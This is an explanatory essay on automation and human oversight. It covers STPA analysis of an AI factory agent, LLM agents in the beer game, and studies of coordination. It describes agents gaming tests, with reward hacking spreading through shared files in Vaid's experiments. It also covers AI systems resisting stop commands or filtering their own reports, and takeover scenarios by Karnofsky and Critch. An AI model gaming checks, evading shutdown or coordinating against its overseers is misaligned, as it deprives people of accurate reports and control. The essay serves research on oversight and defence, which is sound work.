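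Separate safety systems, like those in chemical plants, are a partial answer to Wiener, since they shut a process down without waiting for a person. This works for a furnace temperature but less well for surplus bottles, because how many are too many depends on the market. It works least well for machines that find strategies their designers did not foresee. Wiener already had an example of such a machine in a program that learned to beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

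### Bainbridge: what automation leaves for people to do

Wiener was mainly concerned with the machine, while the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at its operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both.

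Taking over from an automated system requires practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while an unskilled one overshoots and corrects back and forth. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, and she needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which someone responding to a sudden alarm cannot do. The first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run the process manually, but later operators will not have that experience.

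Even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Companies therefore rely on alarms to monitor the plant, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable but not whether they are right.

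She also described how a sound controller can hide a failure. Suppose a furnace is slowly losing its insulation. Every week the controller opens the gas valve a little further, which keeps the temperature on target. After months of this, the valve is fully open and the temperature drops, which is the first sign of trouble the operator sees. Until then her screen has shown normal readings, as the screens at Natanz did, although hers were accurate. A plant can catch this kind of failure earlier by also tracking the controller's output, in this case the position of the valve.

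Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. She also suggested wiring the main readings directly to them and using software displays only for the details, which would have made Stuxnet's deception much harder. She thought the response has to be automatic if a failure takes only seconds, and that nobody should build the process if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

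Operators don't always defer to machines, though. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a 1972 study in which people let the computer make most of the assignments when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. This counts against the idea that busy operators will approve whatever an AI agent proposes. But overriding an agent without checking its proposals is no better as supervision than approving them all. In another study, people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

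Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A factory that inserts wrong recommendations to measure how many its operators catch should therefore do so rarely.

### People who supervise AI agents

Most of Bainbridge's evidence came from process plants and cockpits. *AI and the ironies of automation* extends her argument to office work, where AI agents do the job and a person is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. That essay is commentary, but Carlucci and colleagues provide some evidence from 2026 in their analysis of coding agents at AI companies. They question whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes. They also found that, according to the companies' public documents, reviewers check changes one at a time without judging their combined effect.

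Carlucci and colleagues studied documents rather than people at work, so actual practice may be better. Still, the problem of cumulative change would apply equally to a factory. A supervisor might approve fifty schedule changes in a month, each postponing a machine's maintenance by a few hours for a good reason, and end up with that maintenance a week overdue.

### Accidents without a broken part

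The traditional way to prevent accidents is to look for parts that could break. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank that bursts after moisture gets in and the metal corrodes and weakens. Engineers estimate the probability of each event and put barriers between them. This works well for failures like this, but many modern accidents happen even though every part does what its designers specified.

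Leveson and Thomas describe a car ferry in Washington state that carried rental cars fitted with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferry's movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars ashore. NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a more serious case. Its software had to shut down the engines on touchdown, but the leg sensors also gave a signal when the legs unfolded. The software registered this as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

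The handbook is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. Controllers, which may be people, software or whole organisations, issue commands to keep a process within limits and receive feedback about its state. Each controller acts on its process model, its current picture of what it controls. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often happen when this picture is wrong. At Milford Haven, the operators wrongly believed that a valve was open.

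A STAMP analysis of Milford Haven covers both the faulty valve and why that single fault could mislead everyone for so long.

### Analysing a small factory with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this theory into a four-step method. Suppose the pump maker from the Friday order has three lathes, a furnace and six mobile robots that carry steel and parts. An AI agent can reorder jobs and send the robots anywhere on the floor. A shift supervisor follows the schedule on a screen and can pause the agent. A technician repairs the machines and signs a paper sheet when he enters the lathe bay.

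**Step 1: define the losses and hazards.** The losses are injuries, damaged machines or parts, and late deliveries. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst circumstances. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a broken component in a hazard, because that would narrow the search too early, and against the word "unsafe", because it explains nothing. Hazards here include a robot moving in an area where a person is working, the furnace heating a part with the settings for a different one, and a machine running past its maintenance date. The analyst reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as that robots must not move where a person is working. If a robot breaks that constraint, a further one requires the plant to detect the robot and stop it before it hits anyone.

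The second step is to draw the control structure. The supervisor sets priorities for the agent and can pause it. The agent sends job orders to the production software and destinations to the robots. It receives the status of each machine, scans of parts and the robots' positions. The supervisor receives the schedule. No line runs from the technician to the agent, which is a gap in the structure.

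In step 3, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by asking, for each command, what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was harmful, gave it at the wrong time, or continued it for too long or too short a time. Barrett and colleagues expect problems of timing and duration to be especially hard to overcome with AI, because it can act much faster than people.

**Step 4: explain how each one could happen.** The table combines the results of step 3 with the missing feedback behind each action.

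| Controller | Unsafe control action | Kind | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sends a robot into the lathe bay while the technician is there | Harmful command | Only the paper sheet records that he is in the bay |
| Agent | Leaves robots blocking an exit during a fire alarm | No command | The alarm has no link to the agent |
| Agent | Swaps two jobs after a worker has loaded the furnace, so the settings no longer fit the parts | Too late | The production software lists the furnace as empty until its door closes |
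| Agent | Keeps a lathe on urgent work past its maintenance date | Too long | Maintenance dates are in a separate program |
| Supervisor | Lets the agent carry on while robots crowd around the furnace | No command | Her screen shows late orders but not robot positions |
| Supervisor | Pauses the agent once a robot is already in the bay | Too late | Her screen updates once a minute |
| Supervisor | Ends a pause before the technician has left | Too short | Nothing tells her when he has finished |

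The case in the first row could happen like this. The technician switches off a lathe to change its drive belt, and its status becomes "idle", the same as for a lathe with no work. An urgent order arrives, so the agent assigns it to the idle lathe and sends a robot with the steel. Every device has worked, and the agent has pursued the aim its owner gave it. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot covers the 30 metres to the bay in 20 seconds, so it may arrive before the supervisor's screen updates.

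An analyst also has to consider correct commands that don't work. The supervisor might pause the agent in time, but the pause might stop only new commands while the robots finish trips they have already started. Such scenarios are easy to miss. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to build them, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

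The remedies are simple. A switch at the entrance to the bay could change the lathe's status to "under repair" and stop the robots without going through the agent. The pause button should also stop the robots. A more capable AI model might infer from an earlier fault report that somebody was repairing the lathe, but a switch is cheaper and more dependable.

### What the method does not yet cover

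Leveson and Thomas write that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario those methods found and many more, with less time and effort. They helped develop STPA, so they are not neutral. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same material. Barrett and colleagues add that no technique can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

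Barrett and colleagues have compiled a catalogue of AI-related causes for analysts to use in the last two steps. One entry describes an AI system whose goals differ from those its designer intended, and which obeys a command to stop only when stopping doesn't interfere with those goals. The pump maker's supervisor would have trouble detecting such a system if it also wrote the reports she relied on, as factory manager agents can. Her feedback would then pass through the system she was supposed to control, as the readings did at Natanz. She would need part counts and robot positions directly from the factory floor.

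The catalogue covers only the simple case in which people control a process that contains AI, and only while that process is running. It leaves out AI systems that act as the controller, as the pump maker's agent does, although STPA itself can handle software controllers. It also leaves out controllers that combine people and AI, AI systems that change their own training, and the managers and regulators above the operators.

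Barrett and colleagues don't claim that the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if nobody could control such a system, modelling it might at least show this and so give a reason not to build it. This is optimistic, because the drawing of the pump maker's plant would look the same whether the agent was weak or strong. The analyst would have to test the agent to learn what it could do with its connections.

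Systems with several AI agents, or with no single controller, are also missing. The pump maker might use one agent for the schedule and another for the robots, while its steel supplier uses a third. An analyst can draw all three, but has to know in advance who commands whom and what information each one has. Agents that exchange messages in ordinary language can make arrangements that the drawing doesn't show. The supplier's agent might offer earlier deliveries if the scheduling agent always ordered in large batches, and the robot agent might then make room for the steel by stacking finished parts in an aisle. Each agent would stay within its permissions, and the supervisor would find that the blocked aisle resulted from three commands that each seemed reasonable.

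## The beer game and teams of AI agents: do machines coordinate better than people?

The blocked aisle at the pump maker was a failure of coordination among machines. People who worry about a single controller expect the opposite, that AI systems will act together so well that nobody can keep up with them. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Industrial output, and the power that comes with it, depend on many parties acting jointly.
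2. AI systems can act jointly better than people, because owners can copy them, they share information cheaply, they work fast, and they neither strike nor defect.
3. People cannot match this in the time that matters.
4. The systems pursue aims that differ from people's.

If all four hold, people could lose control of production to machines that are individually no cleverer than they are.

### Numbers and copies

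In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, imagines an AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

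The result depends heavily on how much compute training takes. If training took only 10^26 operations and running each copy took as much compute as before, the same arithmetic would give about 30,000 copies. That could still be enough for industry, since a company running fifty copies in each of a hundred plants needs only 5,000.

Karnofsky's numbers do not show that the copies would act together. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and leaves the reason to later posts. He says only that they would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. The copies could easily find a way to communicate, but it is harder to assume that they would share an aim.

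Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives reasons to expect AI agents to coordinate closely. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai learns about his company from filtered reports, but a central AI system could absorb what all its copies had seen and send out new copies with that knowledge. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" and no employees working for anything but the company's profit. He is 25 percent sure that this picture is roughly right.

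A plant in Ohio might find a furnace setting that halves its scrap. Today its engineers would write a report, colleagues at other plants would doubt it, and someone would fly over to demonstrate. If copies of one system ran all the plants, every furnace of the same type could have the new setting within the hour, but a bad setting would spread just as fast.

### Where the argument can fail

The first premise is much more convincing for running factories than for stopping them. Stopping them takes little coordination, as Chile's truck owners showed in 1972. People are at a greater disadvantage when they want to keep production going under different control.

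The second premise depends on copies cooperating, but they may compete for the same steel if each pursues its own plant's delivery targets, as Dick's autofacs competed for tungsten. Patel's company would therefore avoid internal disagreements only if its owner gave every copy the same aim and training didn't add others.

People will also have AI help, which weakens the third premise. Ten plant managers who wanted to overrule a controller could have AI advisers monitor it, carry messages and draft a joint plan. Karnofsky answers a similar objection, that rival companies and governments would all have AI and keep each other in check. He thinks this wouldn't help if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, because the helpers would then work against people. That follows from his premises, but he assumed the coordination at the start. If some of the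 helpers are loyal, the managers have a real chance of overruling the controller. They would be wise to choose advisers that aren't copies of it.

Even with loyal AI advisers, managers still have to decide whether to trust a plan they have just read, and that is the slowest step. They could authorise their AI system in advance to stop the controller by itself, but then they would depend on a second machine's judgement. Waiting for clear evidence of trouble is also risky. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to revolutions, in which people quickly turn to fighting once they see a chance to succeed together.

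Large organisations have drawbacks, too, and AI may not remove all of them. The economist Ronald Coase explained companies as a way to avoid the expense of constant bargaining, such as hiring staff anew every morning. Patel concludes that AI firms will grow much larger because communication inside them takes so little effort. But he accepts the writer Gwern Branwen's point that internal planning is limited by its need for an outside measure of success, which for a company is profit and loss. A group of factories that mostly supplied itself would have few market prices by which to detect bad plans, much like the planners Hayek criticised.

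Patel also expects shareholders to have more trouble than they do now, because AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would still know almost nothing. This supports the fourth premise, since the aims of a company and its owners could diverge without any rebellion. Competition might push owners to accept that risk.

Experiments can help show whether AI systems coordinate better than people. One useful test is the beer game, which business schools have used since the 1960s.

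### The beer game

In the beer game, four players run a supply chain. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, the factory decides how many cases to brew, and the other players decide how many to order. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. The team tries to minimise its total cost, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

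Everyone starts with 12 cases and orders 4 a week. In week 5, customer demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there. Suppose each player orders what his own customer has just ordered, plus half of any shortfall below 12 cases, and ignores the beer already on its way. In week 5 the retailer receives 4 cases and sells 8, so his stock falls from 12 to 8. He orders 8 cases to cover demand and 2 towards the shortfall. A week later the wholesaler sees this order for 10 cases and adds half of his own shortfall. The table shows the orders, rounded up to whole cases.

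| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 26 | 31 | 25 |

By week 8 the factory is starting to brew 25 cases a week for customers who want 8. The wholesaler has 58 cases on order, about seven weeks of sales, and he will order 25 more in week 9 because his shelves are still empty. Each order looks reasonable to the person placing it, but once the beer arrives, the players will have far too much and will nearly stop ordering. Economists call this growth in order swings along a supply chain the bullwhip effect.

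Real players react more slowly but make the same mistake. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper published in *Management Science* two years later, analysed games played by students and executives. The average team's costs were $2,028, compared with $204 in a simulation where all four players followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. On average, the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, in week 20. Sterman had records of 48 games but used only 11, because the players made too many bookkeeping errors in the others. He thinks this selection slightly favoured the better teams.

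The simulated players couldn't talk to each other either, so the tenfold difference in cost came from how people ordered. Sterman estimated that the average player took account of only about a third of the beer already on order. In a team named Grizzly, the player running the factory ignored it completely. The distributor's orders rose to 20 cases, the factory's rose to 50, and its stock later reached 69. When Sterman asked players to sketch customer demand after the game, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, blaming customers for swings that the players had caused.

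*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue in which human players could see stocks along the whole chain. This extra information weakened the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

### Language models in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the four players with AI agents all running on the same language model and compared them with teams of Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. The table gives average total costs for a 20-week game.

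| Players | Average cost | Share of the student average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 366% |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 221% |
| Student teams | $3,207 | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini, with customer demand shared and a spending limit | $1,596 | 50% |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | 23% |
| Small Qwen model, with customer demand shared and a spending limit | $652 | 20% |

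The Qwen model has only a few billion parameters. The paper's text calls it Qwen-3 4B, while the table of costs lists Qwen2.5 3B.

The paper's claim that AI agents cut costs by up to 80 percent compared with people comes from the best result. However, four of the eleven student teams did very badly, which raised the students' average cost. The median team spent $1,735, and seven teams spent less than GPT-5 mini did on average. The Qwen model did better. Only one student team beat its average, and none did once the model had the extra information and spending limit. Long and colleagues also left out a team that had spent $208,920, which makes the students look better. So the best agents coordinated better than almost any student team, and GPT-5 mini played about as well as an ordinary one. All of these were small or older models by late 2026.

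The experiments also tested whether sharing information helps machines. A central agent that could see the whole chain passed on data but made no decisions. When it shared only current customer demand, costs fell by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. When it added five weeks of history and an analysis of the swings, GPT-4o mini improved further, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Telling agents about stocks along the chain often strengthened the bullwhip effect, although the same information helps people. Patel's central system, which absorbs everything its copies see, would therefore have to be good at ignoring most of it. In a footnote, he wonders whether a narrow channel between AI systems might be useful because it would force them to compress what they know.

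#### Errors that grow along the chain

The agents were also inconsistent. Long and colleagues ran the same game 30 times with the same customer demand, and the Qwen agents' orders differed from run to run, slightly at the retailer and widely at the factory. These differences remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents must have caused them.

A simplified model of the supply chain explains the growth. The variance of a stage's orders has two parts, one passed on from customer demand and one caused by the agents' own inconsistency. Suppose every stage aims to have enough beer in stock and on order to cover θ weeks of expected demand, and gives the newest order a weight of λ when it updates its forecast. Each stage then multiplies the variance it receives by at least

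Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

If θ is 4 and λ is 0.1, Γ is about 2, so the variance roughly doubles at each stage. Inconsistency adds variance at every stage, and the stages further up the chain amplify it. If each agent's target stock has a random error with a variance of 1, the variance of orders is at least 2 at the retailer and at least 29 at the factory, even when customer demand never changes.

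A common remedy for inconsistent language models is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Having each agent do this with 10 or even 100 samples barely reduced the swings, because the samples shared biases such as overreacting to a backlog. A company that ran a hundred copies of a planner to check each other's work could have the same problem.

Imposing a fixed budget on each agent worked better. It cut the untrained Qwen model's average cost in a 25-week game by 22 percent and its highest cost by 45 percent. The budget stops an excessive order before it reaches the next stage, but it doesn't make the agents better planners.

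#### Coordination without messages

Training improved the agents further. One Qwen model played all four roles in many simulated games with random demand. After each batch, the training method compared the costs that followed each decision with those that followed the same role's decision in the same week of the other games, then made the cheaper decisions more likely. In the standard 25-week game, the model's average cost fell from $1,585 to $952. Its highest cost in 30 runs fell from $2,847 to $1,353, which is less than the best of the six student teams spent in a game of that length.

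Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of the four roles, using only that role's costs, and these models did worse than the untrained model. They attribute the difference to the lack of a system-wide view. But the best version of joint training also rewarded each decision based on that stage's own later costs. The benefit of joint training therefore probably came from pooling the experience of all four roles in one model, rather than from rewarding the agents for a common result.

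This result supports the second premise and should worry a supervisor. The four trained agents coordinated without exchanging any messages except orders for beer, because each was a copy of a model that had practised every role. A company monitoring its agents' conversations would have found nothing. The failure of the separately trained models also gives some support to Domin's plan in *R.U.R.* to make robots from different factories strangers to one another, though doing poorly at a shared task is different from refusing to unite.

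The game does not test the case that matters most for centralised control, in which one controller sees all four stocks and places all the orders. Each agent saw only its own part of the chain, so even copies of one model were not a single controller acting on shared information. A single controller would not have to guess why its customer was suddenly ordering more. It would still face the three-week delay, but it could plan for it once instead of four times. The game also gives every player the same aim, so it measures skill at coordination but does not show whether agents with conflicting instructions would cooperate.

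### Building factories in a game

Players of the beer game choose one number a week, whereas running a factory involves building and repairing things. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tested language models on this side of production in Factorio, a computer game in which players extract raw materials and build increasingly automated factories. The models played by writing programs. In one setting they had 24 set tasks with fixed resources, and in the other they had unlimited time to build the largest factory they could.

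Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 15 of the 24 tasks, and no other model completed more than 10, according to The Decoder. In the open game, models identified electric drills as a way to speed up their growth, but they failed to automate the manufacture of electronic circuits. They were weak at spatial reasoning and at diagnosing errors. Hopkins and colleagues later extended the set to 33 tasks.

These scores date from March 2025 and exclude the reasoning models of the time, so they are a baseline and a poor guide to what models could build in late 2026. The mistakes in Factorio also went beyond spatial reasoning. A factory manager has to find out why a production line has stopped, and a controller that does this badly will coordinate its machines around the wrong diagnosis. The tasks measured how well one agent builds. A large factory could be a good test of whether ten agents build faster than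 one or get in each other's way.

### One agent or a team

Putting several agents on a problem doesn't reliably improve the result. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on business tasks, either as a single agent reasoning step by step or as a team. The agents in a team either debated each other or discussed the problem cooperatively until they agreed.

One task was a beer game in which the AI played only the retailer and the other three players followed fixed equations. With the model DeepSeek-V3, discussion cut costs by about a quarter compared with a single agent, while debate raised them by a sixth. With GPT-4.1, debate cut costs by about 40 percent and discussion made almost no difference. The better kind of team depended on the model, so a company could not have known in advance which to choose.

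In another task, the AI made plans for a simulated company that sells professional services, choosing how many people to employ, which projects to accept and when to do them. Teams earned between 8 and 25 percent less than a single agent in all four comparisons. They also did worse in simulated consulting interviews. Yang and colleagues did not limit every method to the same amount of computing, so the teams' worse results were not due to having less of it. The researchers conclude that no method was consistently best, and they found the same with newer models.

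One possible reason is that a plan for workers, projects and deadlines has to fit together, and a compromise between several plans may fit worse than any of them. The copies also share blind spots, as the repeated votes in the beer game did. Teams should do better on work that divides into separate parts and needs no agreement, such as checking forty machines for wear. Much of a factory's work is like this, but scheduling is not, because moving one job affects all the others. This gives a factory's owner a practical reason to use one planner and many helpers, which also concentrates control.

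### How cheating spread among agents

Agents that share their work can also learn the wrong things from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

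Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. It cheated if it wrote code to return the wrong answer that the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of code their teammates had submitted, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

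The table shows how often agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated. The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with nothing in the file yet | 33% |
| Only honest work in the file | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the file, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
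| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The cheating in new teams came from one sentence, which told agents that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the teams' instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

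He offers two explanations for the spread. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the file may show agents a method that works. The labels changed the results a great deal, and some agents wrote that the label was their reason, which supports the first explanation. But many agents copied cheats marked as rejected, which supports the second, so both are probably at work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and left out the labels. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11 percent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12 percent.

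Some of the results are more reassuring. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so cheating depends heavily on the task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 percent cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

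Most of Vaid's agents cheated only after seeing a cheat, and they had no common plan. Their behaviour was still joint in a way, though nobody ordered it, and it spread through the same shared records that should make copies efficient. Suppose inspection agents in forty plants share a log, and one of them finds that a faulty circuit board passes if it photographs the board again from another angle. The log records a pass, other agents read it and do the same, and managers see the pass rate rise in all forty plants at once. They could easily mistake this for the fast learning that Patel describes.

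A central AI controller would have the same difficulty as the managers because it would rely on the same log. Easy sharing of information therefore doesn't guarantee that the controller keeps control of its own copies. It could leave both the people and the controller with a false picture of production, as at Natanz, even if nobody had attacked the plant.

The experiments suggest some defences. A plant could accept work only after a test that the agents cannot see, such as an electrical test of boards pulled at random. Honest agents need a way to warn the others early, since the warnings that worked came before any acceptance, and notes left in the file had almost no effect. Catching a cheat is not enough if other agents can still read the record of it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting the record would stop the cheating from spreading, and a factory that deleted it would have to keep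 a copy for its investigators.

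## The Production Web: automated companies that leave people behind

The agents in Vaid's experiments spread cheating without a plan or a leader. In March 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, described how people could lose control of a whole economy in a similar way. In his scenario, the Production Web, many automated companies trade with each other without a single controller, and each does roughly what its owners asked for.

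### How the web forms

Critch's post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, opens with competing tech companies selling "management assistants" that read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff for them. Those who don't use it this way lose ground, so nearly all firms automate. One firm then builds an assistant for engineers, which can also improve the management software.

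The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of firm, the precision manufacturer, can use robots to build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Together these firms can supply one another with everything they need. A mine sells metal to a manufacturer, the manufacturer builds machines for a power company, and the power company supplies the mine. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

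People benefit at first because goods become very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The courts are little help because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting low prices.

By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing harmful objectives, they cannot shut the companies down, because the plants are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out. A farmland shortage is the most plausible of these, because a machine economy would have to grow enormously before it affected the oxygen in the air.

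Critch wrote two more versions of the story, changing who does what:

| | Management first | Engineering first | Banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies automate first | Managers' decisions | Engineers' programming | Managers' decisions |
| What they automate next | Engineering, including upgrades to the management software | Decisions about what to build | Engineering, as in the first version |
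| Banks | Too slow, so companies stop using them | Too slow, so companies stop using them | Some automate themselves and keep the business |
| Regulators | Lose the paper trail | Lose the paper trail | Demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules attract the companies, and strict countries give way or decline |
| Outcome | People die out | People die out | People die out |

In the third version, people also ask their governments for a shutdown. The governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

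### Competition as a control loop

Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to continue when something disturbs it and that it doesn't matter much which agent performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

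He thinks competitive pressure keeps the Production Web on course as a control loop keeps a furnace at its set temperature. Suppose a person at the pump maker takes four hours to approve each steel purchase, while a rival's agent closes a deal in four minutes. When a supplier has one load left, the rival gets it. The pump maker can abolish the approval or lose orders. Either way, a larger share of the world's pumps now comes from companies that buy steel without human approval. If a manager brings the approval back, the company will face the same choice again.

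Nobody chose the outcome that competition between these companies produces, so nobody can adjust it the way an engineer adjusts a furnace's set point. Shutting down one company, or making its software more obedient, would send its customers to the others. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each system. A law requiring human approval of all large steel purchases would not put the pump maker at a disadvantage if it also covered rivals abroad.

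The three versions illustrate this claim but aren't evidence for it, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. He relies on readers finding the market forces realistic, and the strength of those forces is an empirical question. Customers don't always choose the fastest supplier, and a careful one may win their business after a rival's agent makes a mistake, such as ordering the wrong steel.

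Because it has no centre, the Production Web also avoids some of the weaknesses that a single machine has in the earlier stories. Nobody holds an essential formula, as Čapek's managers did, and no single command would stop every plant. Dick's autofacs had no centre either, but they fought over tungsten, which companies in the Production Web could buy from each other.

### Would a loyal company do this?

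In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what their users want), asked why any company would want production for its own sake. If the AI system running a mine served its shareholders faithfully, it would automate the mine, trade with other fast companies and reinvest most of the profits. But the profits would still belong to the shareholders, and if food ran short, the system would put as much effort into securing farmland for them as into securing ore. It would also tell the board that things were going wrong. Christiano concluded that the story depends on the systems being disloyal, so the best remedy is to make each one loyal.

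Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards stop doing this, but any board that stopped alone would put its company at a disadvantage. He argued that in such a contest, entities that plan to use their resources only to acquire more tend to beat those that also have other goals.

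Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. He also doubted that purely acquisitive systems would win so easily, since people who care about human welfare can reinvest too, and could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living with a small fraction of their wealth.

Much depends on how far loyalty to people slows a company's growth. Suppose a company that reinvests everything grows by 30 percent a year. A second company pays 5 percent of its profits to people and grows by 28.5 percent. After ten years it is 89 percent as large as the first, and after thirty years 71 percent. A third company keeps its board meetings, which halve its growth to 15 percent a year. After ten years it is 29 percent as large as the first, and after thirty years less than 3 percent. Christiano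 is right if people only need a share of the profits, but Critch is right if they also need time to supervise. Loyalty would still help in Critch's case, because a system that can predict what the board would say needs fewer meetings.

Neither had data, but each said what would help persuade him. Christiano wanted an example of a decision by a loyal automated chief executive that harms its own shareholders. He also wanted to know how, for instance, the American and Chinese widget industries would work together at the expense of both countries, even though each would normally sell its know-how rather than share it. Critch asked for a particular decision in the story that shows a system to be badly misaligned with its owner. He said he would put more weight on alignment research if trillion-dollar tech companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want, but he did not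 expect them to stop.

Company records could settle part of the dispute. They would show whether boards review their AI systems' decisions less often in industries where rivals have automated, and whether owners can still change a decision or withdraw their money when they ask. Critch expects boards to review decisions less often even where the systems follow instructions.

Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought governments would step in. At the time, the United States, its allies and China produced roughly 40 percent of the world's output, and they are few enough to make a deal. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they too were going to die. Critch thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at 3 percent at most.

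### Later versions

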